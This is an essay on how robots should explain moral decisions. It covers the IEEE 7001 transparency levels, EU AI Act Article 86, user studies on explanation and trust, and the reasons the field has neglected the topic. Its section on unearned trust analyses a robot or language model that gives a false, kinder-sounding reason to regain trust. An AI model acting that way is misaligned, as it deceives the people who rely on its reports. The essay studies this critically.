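The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard, IEEE 7001-2021, for measuring how transparent a robot or other autonomous system is (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the standard works, based on an earlier draft. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient. Since recipients differ, a system gets a separate transparency level, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups.

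The levels set different demands for users and for accident investigators. A robot reaches level 1 for users if it comes with a manual that explains how it will behave, and level 2 if the manual is an interactive guide or simulation. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?" The draft leaves level 5 undefined for users. For investigators, each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

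| Level | What the draft requires | What an investigator could learn about the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the scene around the robot | Where the robot and the patient were |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Whether the robot detected the bed, how it moved and who gave it orders |
| 3 | High-level decisions as well, in a standard format | When the robot chose the ward |
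| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | That the ward route had the lower total cost |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | How the events fitted together |

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to an invented cleaning robot for hospitals, which makes a useful comparison with the medicine robot.

| Group | Levels for the cleaning robot | Suggested change for the medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
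| Users | 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive guide | Add 3 and 4, so that nurses can ask "why" and "what if" |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2: it is recognisably a machine, and people can find out what data it stores | None |
| Safety certifiers | 3: safety certificates, validation records and a simulation | None |
| Accident investigators | 3: a standard log that includes high-level decisions | Raise to 4, so that the log includes reasons |
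| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4: quality certification, ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails | None |

The cleaning robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds, so it does not have to explain why it acts. The medicine robot weighs patients' sleep against time, and a warning light cannot convey that trade-off.

The standard's grouping creates a problem for patients, who count as bystanders because they did not ask for the medicine and don't operate the robot. Winfield and colleagues describe the levels for bystanders as covering whether people can tell that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them. The "why" function is for users. A hospital could therefore follow the draft and still buy a robot that explains its decisions to the nurse but not to the patient it woke.

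A system also complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so "complies with IEEE 7001" means little unless the maker lists the levels. Even level 4 for investigators does not specify moral reasons, so an explanation such as "Chose the ward because its total score was lower" would seem to satisfy it. To judge the choice, an investigator would also need the rejected corridor route, the number of patients the robot expected to wake on each route, the quarter of a minute it added to a route's score for each patient, and the name of whoever set that figure. If the planner used an ethical principle, the log should record which one was active that night and whether anyone had changed it.

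### The right to explanation in the EU

IEEE 7001 does not give the patient or the nurse a legal right to an answer, but Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) creates a narrow right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of an AI system in certain high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including uses in education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

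The article does not mention robots, and it makes no difference whether an AI system has a body. Choosing a route through a hospital is not a listed use, so the man in the ward would have no claim under Article 86, even though the robot woke him. The nurse might have one if the hospital used an AI system to assess her performance from the robot's records and then dismissed her, because evaluating workers is a listed use. The hospital would then have to explain her dismissal, not the robot's behaviour. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the right was to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, the category on which the right depends.

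### One decision, several listeners

On the night of the fall, the same decision calls for at least three accounts.

| Listener | What to provide | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | "I'm delivering medicine and took the quick way through your ward. You're not in danger." | Route costs, other patients |
| The nurse | The corridor would have let four patients sleep but taken two minutes longer. The robot counts waking four people as a one-minute delay. | Sensor readings |
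| The investigator | Both routes with their predicted effects, the moral values and who set them, all orders, and the raw log | Personal data that has no bearing on the fall |

The patient's version is the easiest to get wrong. "I'm delivering medicine" is shorter, true and reassuring, but it leaves out that the robot had another route. Programmers who need the robot to be brief will be tempted to omit this, since including it takes extra words. Half a sentence about the other route is enough to let the patient know that he has something to complain about.

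Interpretation helps the patient and the nurse but can hinder the investigator. The IEEE 7001 working group disagreed over whether a system should supply a plain log or put its data into context, because a system that interprets its own behaviour may introduce bias or error. The investigator can avoid this risk by starting from the raw log, but that log would be no use to the patient.

Privacy can limit what a robot should tell some listeners. An investigator may need to know that the patient in bed 3 had taken a sedative, since that could explain the fall. If the robot told a passing visitor that it had avoided bed 3 because of the sedative, it would be giving its real reason but betraying the patient's confidence. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, some of a robot teddy bear's explanations might similarly reveal personal information about the child who owns it. The robot therefore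 needs to know who is asking before it decides how much of its reason to give. When it can't tell, it should say only that it avoided the bed for a patient's sake.

The black box should also record what the robot said. If the robot told the patient that the corridor was blocked, but the log shows that it was clear, the investigator has found a second fault.

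## Testing whether a moral explanation informs people or only reassures them

A man woken by the hospital robot may go back to sleep satisfied if it tells him he is in no danger, but still not know whether it will wake him again tomorrow. An explanation informs a listener if it helps them judge the robot more accurately, for example by helping them predict what it will do in a new situation. It reassures them if it makes them blame the robot less, trust it more or feel that they understand it. A good explanation may do both, but a false or empty one can also reassure people, so experiments have to measure the two effects separately.

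### Predicting the robot's next verdict

Krarup and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to make predictions. Participants read the trolley problem and a robot's verdict on it, with a reason. They then read the footbridge case and predicted how the same robot would judge it, regardless of their own views, by rating how likely it was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

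There were six groups, one for each combination of three principles and two forms of explanation. Non-contrastive explanations included a judgment only of pulling the lever, and contrastive explanations also included a judgment of refraining.

| Principle | Verdict and reason in both forms | Added in the contrastive form | Verdict on the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Pulling is permissible because it is not inherently bad. | Refraining is also permissible because it is not inherently bad. | Pushing is forbidden. |
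| Utilitarianism | Pulling is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. | Refraining is impermissible because saving one life is worse than saving five. | Pushing is permitted. |
| Do-no-harm | Pulling is impermissible because it causes one death. | Refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths. | Pushing is forbidden. |

People who read a utilitarian explanation were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing, and less likely to expect it to approve of refraining. These differences were significant for both forms of explanation.

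The most informative comparison is between the two non-contrastive groups that read about deontology and utilitarianism. Both groups learned that the robot permits pulling the lever, and only the reason differed. Anyone who ignored the reason would have made the same prediction in either group, yet the predictions about pushing differed strongly (p < .0001). This is good evidence that people can learn more from a single sentence of moral reasoning than from the verdict alone. The do-no-harm groups provide weaker evidence because their robot had already condemned pulling the lever, so a participant who expected it to condemn the next intervention too would have been right.

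Since every group read an explanation, the study can't show how much each one taught people. Many people already object to pushing the man, so participants in the deontology and do-no-harm groups could have predicted correctly from their own views. In that case, most of the difference between groups came from the utilitarian groups. The differences show only that some people didn't rely on their own moral views, although Krarup's team argues that they show nobody did. The deontological explanation even requires people to rely on their own views to some extent, because they read that pulling a lever is not inherently bad and have to work out for themselves that pushing a man is.

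The footbridge case also can't show whether people can tell deontology from do-no-harm, since both forbid pushing the man. A harmless lie would be a better test, because deontology can forbid it while do-no-harm does not.

None of the differences between the two forms reached significance, although the paper's introduction describes contrastive explanations as more effective in some circumstances. Two differences came close. Among people who read about do-no-harm, those given the contrastive form were more inclined to expect the robot to approve of refraining (p = .065), which was the right answer. Among people who read about deontology, those given the contrastive form were more inclined to expect the robot to approve of neither option (p = .07), which was wrong, because the robot had just told them that doing nothing is not inherently bad. Four verdicts and three principles gave twelve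 such comparisons. If these were independent and the form of explanation made no difference, at least two would still reach p = .07 about one time in five.

Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may compare the chosen option with the alternatives on their own. This seems plausible for the trolley problem, where there are only two options and people are told both. A nurse who does not know which other routes the robot considered would benefit more from hearing about them.

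The paper reports 245 participants after excluding people who took less than 3 or more than 30 minutes, but its six groups add up to 242. The reported 944 degrees of freedom match the smaller number, since four ratings from each of 242 people make 968, minus one for each of the 24 averages being compared. The analysis therefore treated each person's four ratings as independent. They are not, because someone who expects the robot to approve only of pushing will rate the other three verdicts as unlikely. Treating the ratings as independent makes the overall result look more certain than it is, but the biggest differences between groups would probably survive a stricter analysis.

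### Asking people whether they understand

Kasenberg and colleagues asked 89 people directly whether they understood the shopping robot. Each participant received five written conversations and, after each one, rated how far they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it makes decisions, and trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

The conversations came in three versions. In the first, the robot stated its norms in ordinary English and answered follow-up questions. In the second, it gave vague answers that the researchers had written by hand, such as "the alternative would have broken more important rules." In the third, it gave the full content but stated its norms as word-for-word translations of logical formulas.

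| Statement | Share of the variation in ratings explained by the version | Full English answers against vague ones | Full English answers against raw formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what it is communicating | 25% | better (p < .001) | better (p < .001) |
| I understand how it decides | 28% | better (p = .001) | better (p < .001) |
| I trust it to obey norms | 12% | not significant (p = .060) | better (p = .004) |

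The effects on understanding are large, and the effect on trust is smaller. The paper concludes that its method improved trust over both alternatives, but the difference from vague answers was not statistically significant. That comparison matters most for moral explanation, because the vague robot only assures people that it has more important rules, while the full version tells them what the rules are. It is therefore unclear whether people trust a robot more because it states its rules or only because it claims to have some. The full version also contained more conversation, which may have made people feel better informed.

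Nobody checked whether the participants who said they understood the robot were right. Chen's team also left this unchecked for its route explanations, as did Wen's for its refusals. A single prediction question would have helped, such as whether a robot that can afford only one of two items will bring home one or none. Someone who had read "I must leave the store while holding everything" might strongly agree that they understood the robot and then wrongly answer "none".

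The night nurse could take a similar test by predicting which route the robot would choose if twelve patients were asleep in the ward. The robot has told her that the ward route takes three minutes and the corridor five, and that it counts waking four people as a one-minute delay. Twelve sleeping patients would add three minutes to the ward route, for a total of six, so the robot would take the corridor. A nurse who had heard only "I took the patients' sleep into account" might feel just as well informed, but she could not work this out.

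Self-reports are still useful because people who find an answer unintelligible are unlikely to ask a second question, and the low ratings for raw formulas show that even a complete answer can be unintelligible. Predictions have a weakness too, because people can be right for the wrong reason. The nurse might wrongly believe that the robot avoids any ward with more than ten patients and still answer correctly about twelve. Several questions with different numbers and durations would expose her mistake.

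### What people judge when they blame or trust a robot

Unlike blame, which concerns something the robot has already done, trust concerns what it will do next. In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle writes that people who trust someone accept a risk because they expect that person to have certain qualities that keep the risk small. He and Daniel Ullman asked people to sort 41 words and phrases about trust into groups. The words fell into five clusters, which he names competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The first two make up performance trust, and the other three make up moral trust.

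A robot that delivers medicine in three minutes every night but wakes four patients each time would deserve a lot of performance trust and little moral trust. A questionnaire whose only question is "Do you trust this robot?" combines both kinds of trust in one score. If a moral explanation raised that score, researchers could not tell whether people now thought the robot was kinder or only better at finding its way.

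Malle reports that about 20% of people asked to judge a robot's moral trustworthiness decline to do so, especially if the robot looks simple. Averages for moral trust therefore come mostly from people who already think that a robot can have moral qualities. He also reports that people blame a robot more for inaction. This could be a problem for a robot that follows a do-no-harm rule and defends leaving the lever alone by saying that it did nothing to cause the deaths.

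### Justifications under moral disagreement

When norms conflict, a robot will upset somebody whichever norm it breaks. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, studied how the robot can keep people's trust anyway. In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, they compared justifications with mere explanations, which name no norm or value. Justifications did more to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when participants directly disagreed with what the robot had done.

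A night nurse might think a robot should never wake patients. If the robot tells her, "I crossed the ward because it was the shortest route," it only explains its decision. To justify the decision, it could say, "I crossed the ward because a patient in pain was waiting, and I put relieving pain above sleep." If the result applies to her, she will still think the robot was wrong, but she will disapprove less and trust it more than if she heard only about the route.

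Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation while also crediting it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. People can reasonably judge a colleague the same way. The nurse may believe that a doctor chose wrongly between pain and sleep and still prefer him to a doctor who considered neither.

Justifications raised the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, so the effect can't come from the robot simply saying something. They also worked on people who still disagreed with the robot, so they can't work only by persuading people that it was right. The large sample and the replication make a chance result unlikely. But the experiments don't show whether the robot deserves the added trust.

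Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, found much weaker effects. They identified five ways in which people account for a social robot's behaviour: it was advancing its own interests, advancing those of others, or doing what is good, logical or normal. They then had a robot account for morally ambiguous behaviour in each of these ways. When people watched the robot on video, the type of account it gave made no significant difference to their moral judgments or their trust. The effects were also limited when the robot was in the room. The one exception was that people held it less responsible for behaviour that involved liberty or oppression if it had appealed to what is normal.

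The two sets of results may be compatible. A robot that claims to have done what is good has not revealed which norm it broke or what it prioritized, so a listener has little basis for a new judgment. Naming pain and sleep is more specific. But this is only a guess about why the studies differ, and the larger study does not show that moral language will always change people's minds. The exception is also slightly worrying, because a robot that appealed to what is normal got some people to hold it less responsible without telling them anything about why its behaviour was acceptable.

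### Refusals, implausible reasons and apologies

An explanation may not work immediately. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help as soon as they asked. Their trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better over time if the robot had given an explanation. Measuring trust only straight after the refusal would have made the explanation look useless. An explanation could also reassure people at first and then fail once they see what the robot does next. The sample is small, and the players were busy fighting a fire, so the delay may be shorter in a quiet hospital ward. People preferred refusals with a moral reason when Hanson and colleagues let them choose, but even a preferred refusal may reduce trust in the robot.

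The same paper cites Xie and colleagues' finding that people decide whether to delegate a task to a robot by judging its ability and intentions, not just by their overall trust in it. A moral justification mainly concerns intentions, so the nurse could accept that the robot means to let patients sleep and still doubt that it can tell which patients are asleep.

People do not believe everything a robot tells them. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues (2026) studied offers that seem too generous, such as a cookie with two dollars added. Earlier experiments had found that such offers make people imagine "phantom costs", meaning hidden risks or bad intentions, unless they come with a sufficient explanation. In this study, the person or robot explained the offer by saying that they had eaten cookies with friends. Participants found this implausible from a robot but not from a human. Because of this,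 they imagined more phantom costs, trusted the robot less and were less likely to accept its offer.

This gives some protection against invented reasons, but people were judging whether the reason sounded likely, and that can lead them to believe a false reason or doubt a true one. "I thought the ward was empty" would be easy to believe even if the robot's sensors had registered four patients. "I count each patient I wake as fifteen seconds" is true of the hospital robot, but it sounds so odd that a patient might suspect a joke.

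A robot can also respond to a violation without giving a reason. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared five responses: apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. People worked online with a robot that repeatedly let them down, either morally or by performing badly, and gave its response after each failure. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. As its title indicates, the paper favours compensation, which gives the person something besides words. For the man in the ward, compensation might mean that the robot stays out for the rest of the week.

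In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?*, people played cooperative games in a laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating mainly reduced moral trust, and bad play mainly affected trust in the robot's performance. After both kinds of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. The participants had been playing when the robot failed, so they could presumably tell that the denial was false. The study did not test explanations, so it can't show whether a good reason would have worked better than an apology. Someone who hears about a robot's decision afterwards is less able to spot a false denial or a false justification.

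### Trust that the robot has not earned

Two hospital robots cross the ward one night with urgent medicine and wake four patients. One takes patients' sleep seriously and would have gone around by the corridor if the delivery had been routine. The other always takes the shortest route. Both tell the nurse, "The medicine was urgent, and I put urgent treatment above sleep." She has seen the same action and heard the same words from both, so she has no grounds for trusting one more than the other. If this explanation restores her trust in the careful robot, it will also restore her trust in the careless one.

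This is a problem for every experiment that counts restored trust as a success. A designer who aimed to restore trust could do so by making the robot's reasons sound better without changing its decisions. Language models make this easy, since they can produce a considerate reason for almost any action.

The best reply is that a justification gives people real information about the robot's norms. If the nurse learns that the robot ranks urgent treatment above sleep, she can predict more of its behaviour, and it is sensible for her to trust a robot whose priorities she knows. This fits Phillips and Malle's conclusion that people still blame the robot for its action while crediting it with general competence. Listeners who had only been reassured would have less reason to separate the two judgments.

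The reply works for robots whose explanations come from the procedure that made the decision, such as the shopping robot, but not for a learned model whose stated reason may not have influenced its action. The careless robot's justification seems to inform the nurse about its norms, but it is false, so she will predict the robot's next routine delivery less accurately than if it had said nothing.

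The careless robot was justified in crossing the ward that night because the medicine was urgent. This is true whatever led the robot to cross, and the patient in pain is no worse off if the robot's reason was a bad one. But the urgency of that delivery is a poor basis for trusting the robot on later nights, because it will make the same trip with clean towels, which aren't urgent.

According to Malle, people who teach robots adjust their trust closely to the robot's performance, taking into account how difficult each task is. But a teacher watches the robot succeed or fail many times, while the nurse sees one trip through the ward and cannot see the reason for it. The evidence therefore supports showing her what the robot did on other nights, but it does not suggest that she could detect a false reason from the words alone.

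The careless robot also risks a stronger reaction if she finds out. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they could justify several kinds of deception by a robot, treating a justification as a norm that overrides the norm against deceiving. People gave the fewest justifications for hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals something about itself, such as an ability to record, and were most likely to hold someone other than the robot partly responsible for it. A robot that hides the real reason for its decision behind a kinder one is also concealing something about itself. If people judged this the same way, they would also blame the hospital and the manufacturer.

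### Separating information from reassurance

An experiment with the two robots could test whether a justification informs people. Each participant would watch one robot carry urgent medicine across the ward and then hear one of two accounts, each true of one robot and false of the other.

| Robot | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: crosses only with urgent medicine | "The medicine was urgent. Otherwise I let patients sleep." | "It was the shortest route. I don't take sleep into account." |
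| Careless: always takes the shortest route | "It was the shortest route. I don't take sleep into account." | "The medicine was urgent. Otherwise I let patients sleep." |

A further group for each robot would hear no account, which would provide the baseline missing from the footbridge study.

Researchers should measure what people do as well as what they say about trust, because the two can differ. When people questioned Delphi, a program that makes moral judgments, through either a humanlike robot or a web page, they rated it as highly moral and trustworthy. But they also faulted it for not justifying its judgments, and they hesitated to rely on such systems in future, a hesitation that a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed.

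Participants could therefore take charge of the robot for ten routine night deliveries. Each time, they would either let it choose its own route or pay a small fee to send it along the corridor, and they would lose a larger sum for every patient it woke. Participants who understood their robot would always let it choose if it was careful and always pay the fee if it was careless.

Suppose that people who hear no explanation let either robot choose on four nights out of ten. The invented results below show what could happen with three kinds of explanation system.

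| What the robots tell people | Careful robot chooses | Careless robot chooses | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 nights | 4 nights | 4 | 0 |
| Always the truth | 7 nights | 2 nights | 4.5 | 5 |
| Always the considerate account | 7 nights | 7 nights | 7 | 0 |
| Always the false account | 2 nights | 7 nights | 4.5 | −5 |

The rise in the average measures how much an explanation reassures people, and the rise in the difference measures how much it informs them. The considerate account raises the average more than truthful explanations do, but it leaves people unable to tell the robots apart, and those in charge of the careless one would let it wake patients on seven nights. Truthful explanations rightly lower trust in that robot. A study that looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that truthful explanations barely help and that a robot should always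 give the considerate account.

Both robots have done the same thing so far, so participants can respond only to their words. The experiment therefore needs a second part that shows participants the robot's routes on five earlier nights and what it was carrying each time. If their trust follows the evidence, people who heard the careless robot's false account should now stop letting it choose. They might even trust it less than people who heard the same robot admit that it ignores sleep. If they still trust it after seeing that it crossed the ward with towels, the justification has made them discount the evidence, which is worse than only reassuring them.

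Moral disagreement with the robot could distort the results. A participant who thinks no medicine is worth waking patients for might fully understand the careful robot and still send it along the corridor. The researchers should therefore ask about participants' moral views at the start and include prediction questions such as "which route will it take with clean towels?" A wrong prediction would show that the participant misunderstood the robot. Refusing to let the robot choose after predicting its route correctly would show disagreement or caution. The researchers should also ask about blame separately, because after a truthful account someone could reasonably blame the careful robot for what happened that night and still trust it for the next ten nights.

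The experiment could then test real explanation systems instead of the scripted accounts. A program that derives its reasons from each robot's rules would produce a different account for each robot. A language model given only the route and the word "urgent" might produce the considerate account for both. The nurse would then need the robot's record from other nights to find out which robot she had.

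## Why moral explanations have been studied less than explanations of ordinary plans

Researchers have published dozens of methods for explaining why a plan is short, efficient or feasible, but only a few for explaining why a robot's plan is morally acceptable. Part of this gap arises because some relevant work goes by other names. The rest probably has several causes, some much better supported by evidence than others.

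### How many systems explain moral verdicts

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, surveyed methods for explaining plans. None of the 67 works they cite has a title about explaining a moral verdict. They describe four questions people ask about plans: why an action is included, why the planner did not choose another plan, why a policy is the best one, and why a problem has no solution. They mention ethics only in a remark about programs that could give people false explanations. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) has a similar list for planning, covering unsolvable problems, alternative choices and how good a plan is.

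The more recent review by Marfil and colleagues includes a table of nine approaches to making robots explain themselves, which covers plans, failures and collaboration with people, but not moral verdicts. Krarup and Lindner each co-wrote one of the nine, and both have also worked on moral explanations, but the table includes only their work on ordinary plans. The table is meant to give typical examples, not a complete list, so it is weaker evidence than a full count.

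In machine ethics, programs were giving reasons for moral judgments long before explainable planning became a field of its own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some form of ethics built in. Nearly 35% of the machines, or about 17, explained their output, although the survey's table marks several explanations as only partial. These machines included GenEth and all three programs that reason purely from past cases, one of which dates from 1994.

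However, only about a quarter of these 48 machines used a real or simulated robot. The survey's table records no explanations for the 2016 system that ranks ethical concerns or for the 2017 version of HERA.

This agrees with a remark by Krarup and colleagues, who cite six works on ethical decision-making by machines and say that none considers how to generate explanations. The six include the robot that simulates the results of its actions and a method that writes moral norms as constraints on a plan. The remark applies only to those six works, and Krarup's system extends the method that Lindner and Möllney had already developed for HERA. Machines' moral judgments had therefore been explained before, but robots that plan rarely explained theirs.

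### Work under other names

In 2019, Kasenberg's team published the shopping robot's explanations for not stealing, but Krarup and colleagues do not cite this earlier work. Vocabulary may be part of the reason. In the abstract of their 2020 paper on the same method, Kasenberg and colleagues use the terms "objectives" and "preference structure" but never "moral" or "norm", so anyone searching for moral explanations could easily miss it.

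The 2020 planning survey has similar omissions. Chakraborti and colleagues cite two of Langley's papers on explainable agency, but not the one on justified agency. They also exclude goal reasoning, in which an agent can change its own goals, and so omit a 2018 paper on explaining "rebel" agents. They had only six pages and could not cover everything, but this exclusion left out the question of why an agent rebelled, which is often a moral one.

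Tolmeijer and colleagues see a similar problem within machine ethics. They suggest that the field consists of separate clusters of researchers who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters.

Work on norms therefore adds some real methods for moral explanation, including those used in the shopping robot and in the program that Wen's team wrote for refusing orders. Research on command refusal and trust repair adds less than its volume suggests, because most of those experiments measured how people react to particular sentences. The results help designers decide which reasons a robot should mention, but they don't show how it can find the reason that determined its decision. Better labels would make the gap look smaller, but moral explanations would still have been studied less than explanations of ordinary plans.

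### Possible causes

Few researchers have said why the gap exists, so most of the causes below are inferences.

| Possible cause | Stated or inferred | Evidence to expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Planning models contain costs but no moral values. | Inferred from how researchers define planning | Existing methods can explain moral verdicts soon after someone adds the values. |
| Machine ethics aims at right choices, and explainable planning at choices people understand. | Each aim is stated; the effect is inferred | Each field's surveys sort work by its own aim. |
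| Nobody agrees on a standard for correct moral verdicts. | Stated as a problem for machine ethics, not for explanations | Researchers struggle to test moral explanations. |
| Few robots in use reason explicitly about ethics. | Inferred | Users rarely ask robots moral questions. |
| Moral reasons take a long time to compute. | Inferred from running times | Researchers avoid the principles that are slowest to check. |
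| Developers don't want a record that their system chose a harm. | Inferred | Companies publish or store fewer moral reasons than universities do. |

### Missing values and separate aims

In the definition Chakraborti and colleagues use, each action takes the agent from one state to another at a cost, which is a single number. The planner needs costs and preconditions to find a plan, so an explanation can use them without extra work, but someone has to add moral values.

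Once someone supplies the missing values, progress can be quick. Krarup and his co-authors presented their contrastive method for ordinary plans in 2019. They followed it in 2020 with their first paper on comparing the ethics of plans, which used the example of lying to Frank, and in 2022 with the system in the railway example. They could keep the constraint operator and the way of asking questions. One would expect this if the missing values were the main obstacle.

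The missing values are only a minor obstacle in a small example, since the trolley model needs just four nonzero numbers. A real hospital is harder, because designers must decide which facts matter and the robot must detect them. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the ethical machines processed their input automatically, so for most of the others a person had to prepare each case by hand. The missing values explain well why explanations of ordinary plans came first, but they explain less well why so few researchers then added the values, since some existing methods could already have included them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Sukkerd and colleagues that puts into words how different policies compare on several objectives, and the number of patients woken could be one of them.

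There is better evidence for the difference in aims. Lindner and Möllney describe machine ethics as representing values formally so that a system can take them into account when it reasons and decides. Explanation came later in their own project, where HERA was judging actions by 2017 but could not give reasons for its judgments until shortly before their 2019 paper.

The surveys show the same division. Tolmeijer and colleagues sort machine ethics into four types of contribution: representing ethical knowledge, selecting a model, judging actions, and choosing or carrying out actions. They list explanation separately, among the technical features, next to the user interface. The 2020 planning survey sorts methods by what they explain and by whether the explanation is contrastive, selective or adapted to the listener, but it has no category for the values at stake.

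The aims can't fully explain this, since about a third of the ethical machines did explain themselves. How a machine decides also matters. A program that judges a new case by comparing it with an old one can explain its judgment with little extra effort by citing the old case. A system trained with numerical rewards has no comparable reason to offer. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that rewarding outcomes tends to build in the view that only consequences matter. It proposes agents that learn from rewards but base their moral decisions on reasoning about norms. Such an agent could report its moral reasons because it would have used them to decide.

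### Disputed standards

According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, machine ethics has no benchmarks for checking whether a system works as it should, and no consensus on what the correct output is. Each possible standard has problems. Public opinion differs between cultures and can be badly wrong, as it was about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lies. More than half of the papers in their survey evaluated their machines informally or not at all.

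It is hard to test whether a moral verdict is right, but researchers can still test the explanation for it. Without settling whether pushing a man off a bridge is wrong, Krarup's team, for example, could test whether an explanation helps people predict the robot's next verdict. Researchers can also check whether an explanation is faithful to how the robot reached its decision.

Explanations of ordinary plans also spread with little testing on people. Only 13 of the 33 works in the summary table of the 2020 planning survey included a user study, and Chakraborti and colleagues welcomed this as an encouraging rise. The lack of a moral standard may still have discouraged researchers who thought they needed one, but it is a poor reason to avoid the subject, particularly for everyday cases such as waking patients or taking someone's milk, where most people agree about what is bad.

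### Demand from users

If few robots reason about ethics, people have few moral explanations to ask for. The questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected for household robots seem to support this, since none of the question categories concerns morality. Only about 10% were why-questions, and participants rated why-questions the second least important category for a robot to be able to answer.

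The categories hide some moral questions, however, because they sort questions mainly by form. One why-question in the dataset, "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?", is a complaint about permission, much like the flatmate's about the tea robot. Participants also rated questions about potential problems as the most important, including what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation and how it makes sure it acts correctly. Someone who asks what a robot would do if a child walked in is asking about its priorities before it has done any harm.

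The scenarios also raised few moral questions. Participants watched robots fold laundry, cook and tidy up, and they read about a few failures, such as a broken plate. None of the robots in the videos had to choose between one person's interests and another's. The study therefore shows little demand for moral explanations of housework, but it can't show how much people would want them after a robot had harmed someone.

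A robot's actions can raise moral questions even if it doesn't reason about ethics. The delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh was only waiting for a traffic light. The shortage of robots that reason explicitly about ethics may explain why researchers had few systems to study, but it doesn't explain why they would think explanations unnecessary.

### Computing costs and unwelcome records

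Some moral reasons take minutes to compute, and this may have shaped the research. Krarup and colleagues, for example, built explanations for three fairly simple principles and left more intricate ones to future work. But HERA generated explanations under the do-no-harm principle almost instantly, so computing time doesn't explain why so few researchers have built explanations for even the easy cases.

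Fewer researchers have looked for efficient ways to produce moral explanations than explanations of ordinary plans. For ordinary plans, early methods that factored explanations into the planning process were too slow to be practical. Researchers kept working on the problem, and Chakraborti and colleagues report that a later method made planning with explanations no harder than ordinary planning.

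Legal risk might also discourage developers, because a log entry such as "chose to wake four patients to save two minutes" would help a patient's lawyer. If developers avoided such records, moral explanations should come mostly from universities, and companies should store less about why their robots acted. Universities did produce HERA, the shopping robot and Krarup's system, but they also produced much of the work on ordinary explanations. Google DeepMind published a model that cites a written rule when it objects to an instruction, along with cases in which it applied the rule badly. But those objections were meant to prevent harm, which is less awkward for a company to record than harm its robot chose to cause. Without evidence from company logs or developers, this cause remains a guess.

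### Should robots justify themselves?

The lack of research on moral explanations would matter less if robots should not give moral justifications at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual reasons for building machines that can reason morally, including preventing harm, earning public trust, preventing immoral use, and the hope that such machines will reason better than people. They find these reasons inadequate, call for a moratorium on selling such machines, and place the burden of finding better reasons on those who want to build the machines.

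Their critique leads to an objection to moral explanations. To justify an action is to answer for it. A person who gives a bad justification can be blamed, feel the criticism and make amends, but a robot cannot. The hospital robot counts each patient it wakes as a quarter of a minute of delivery time because someone chose that number. If it tells the patient, "I put your sleep below two minutes of delivery time," the word "I" directs his complaint at the robot instead of the hospital and the manufacturer. A more fluent robot would misdirect complaints more effectively, so on this view progress in moral explanation could leave people worse off. The hospital should justify the robot's conduct, and researchers should work on making the hospital do so.

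Doubts about whether robots can be moral agents strengthen the objection. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether "machine ethics" is a consistent idea. Weaker versions of the idea may count a machine as having ethics even though it cannot reflect on what it does, while stronger versions may describe machines that do not yet exist. The article therefore does not discuss machine ethics separately. In an influential classification by the philosopher James Moor, summarised by Tolmeijer and colleagues, only "fully ethical agents" can justify moral judgments, and only humans currently qualify.

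*Ethical Decision Making in Robots* (2016) takes the opposite view. It argues that ethical decisions must be explainable with reasons, and that people can trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots follow and that they follow them predictably. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would not accept this argument as it stands, since public trust is one of the justifications they criticise. The hospital could also publish the robot's principles itself, so the robot would not need to say anything.

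But a published principle would not show the nurse what happened on a particular night. To judge the decision, she needs to know which routes were open, how many sleeping patients the robot detected and how it compared the two plans. The hospital can't give her an honest justification without these facts, and only the robot has recorded them. This argument holds even if the robot is not a moral agent and nobody trusts it.

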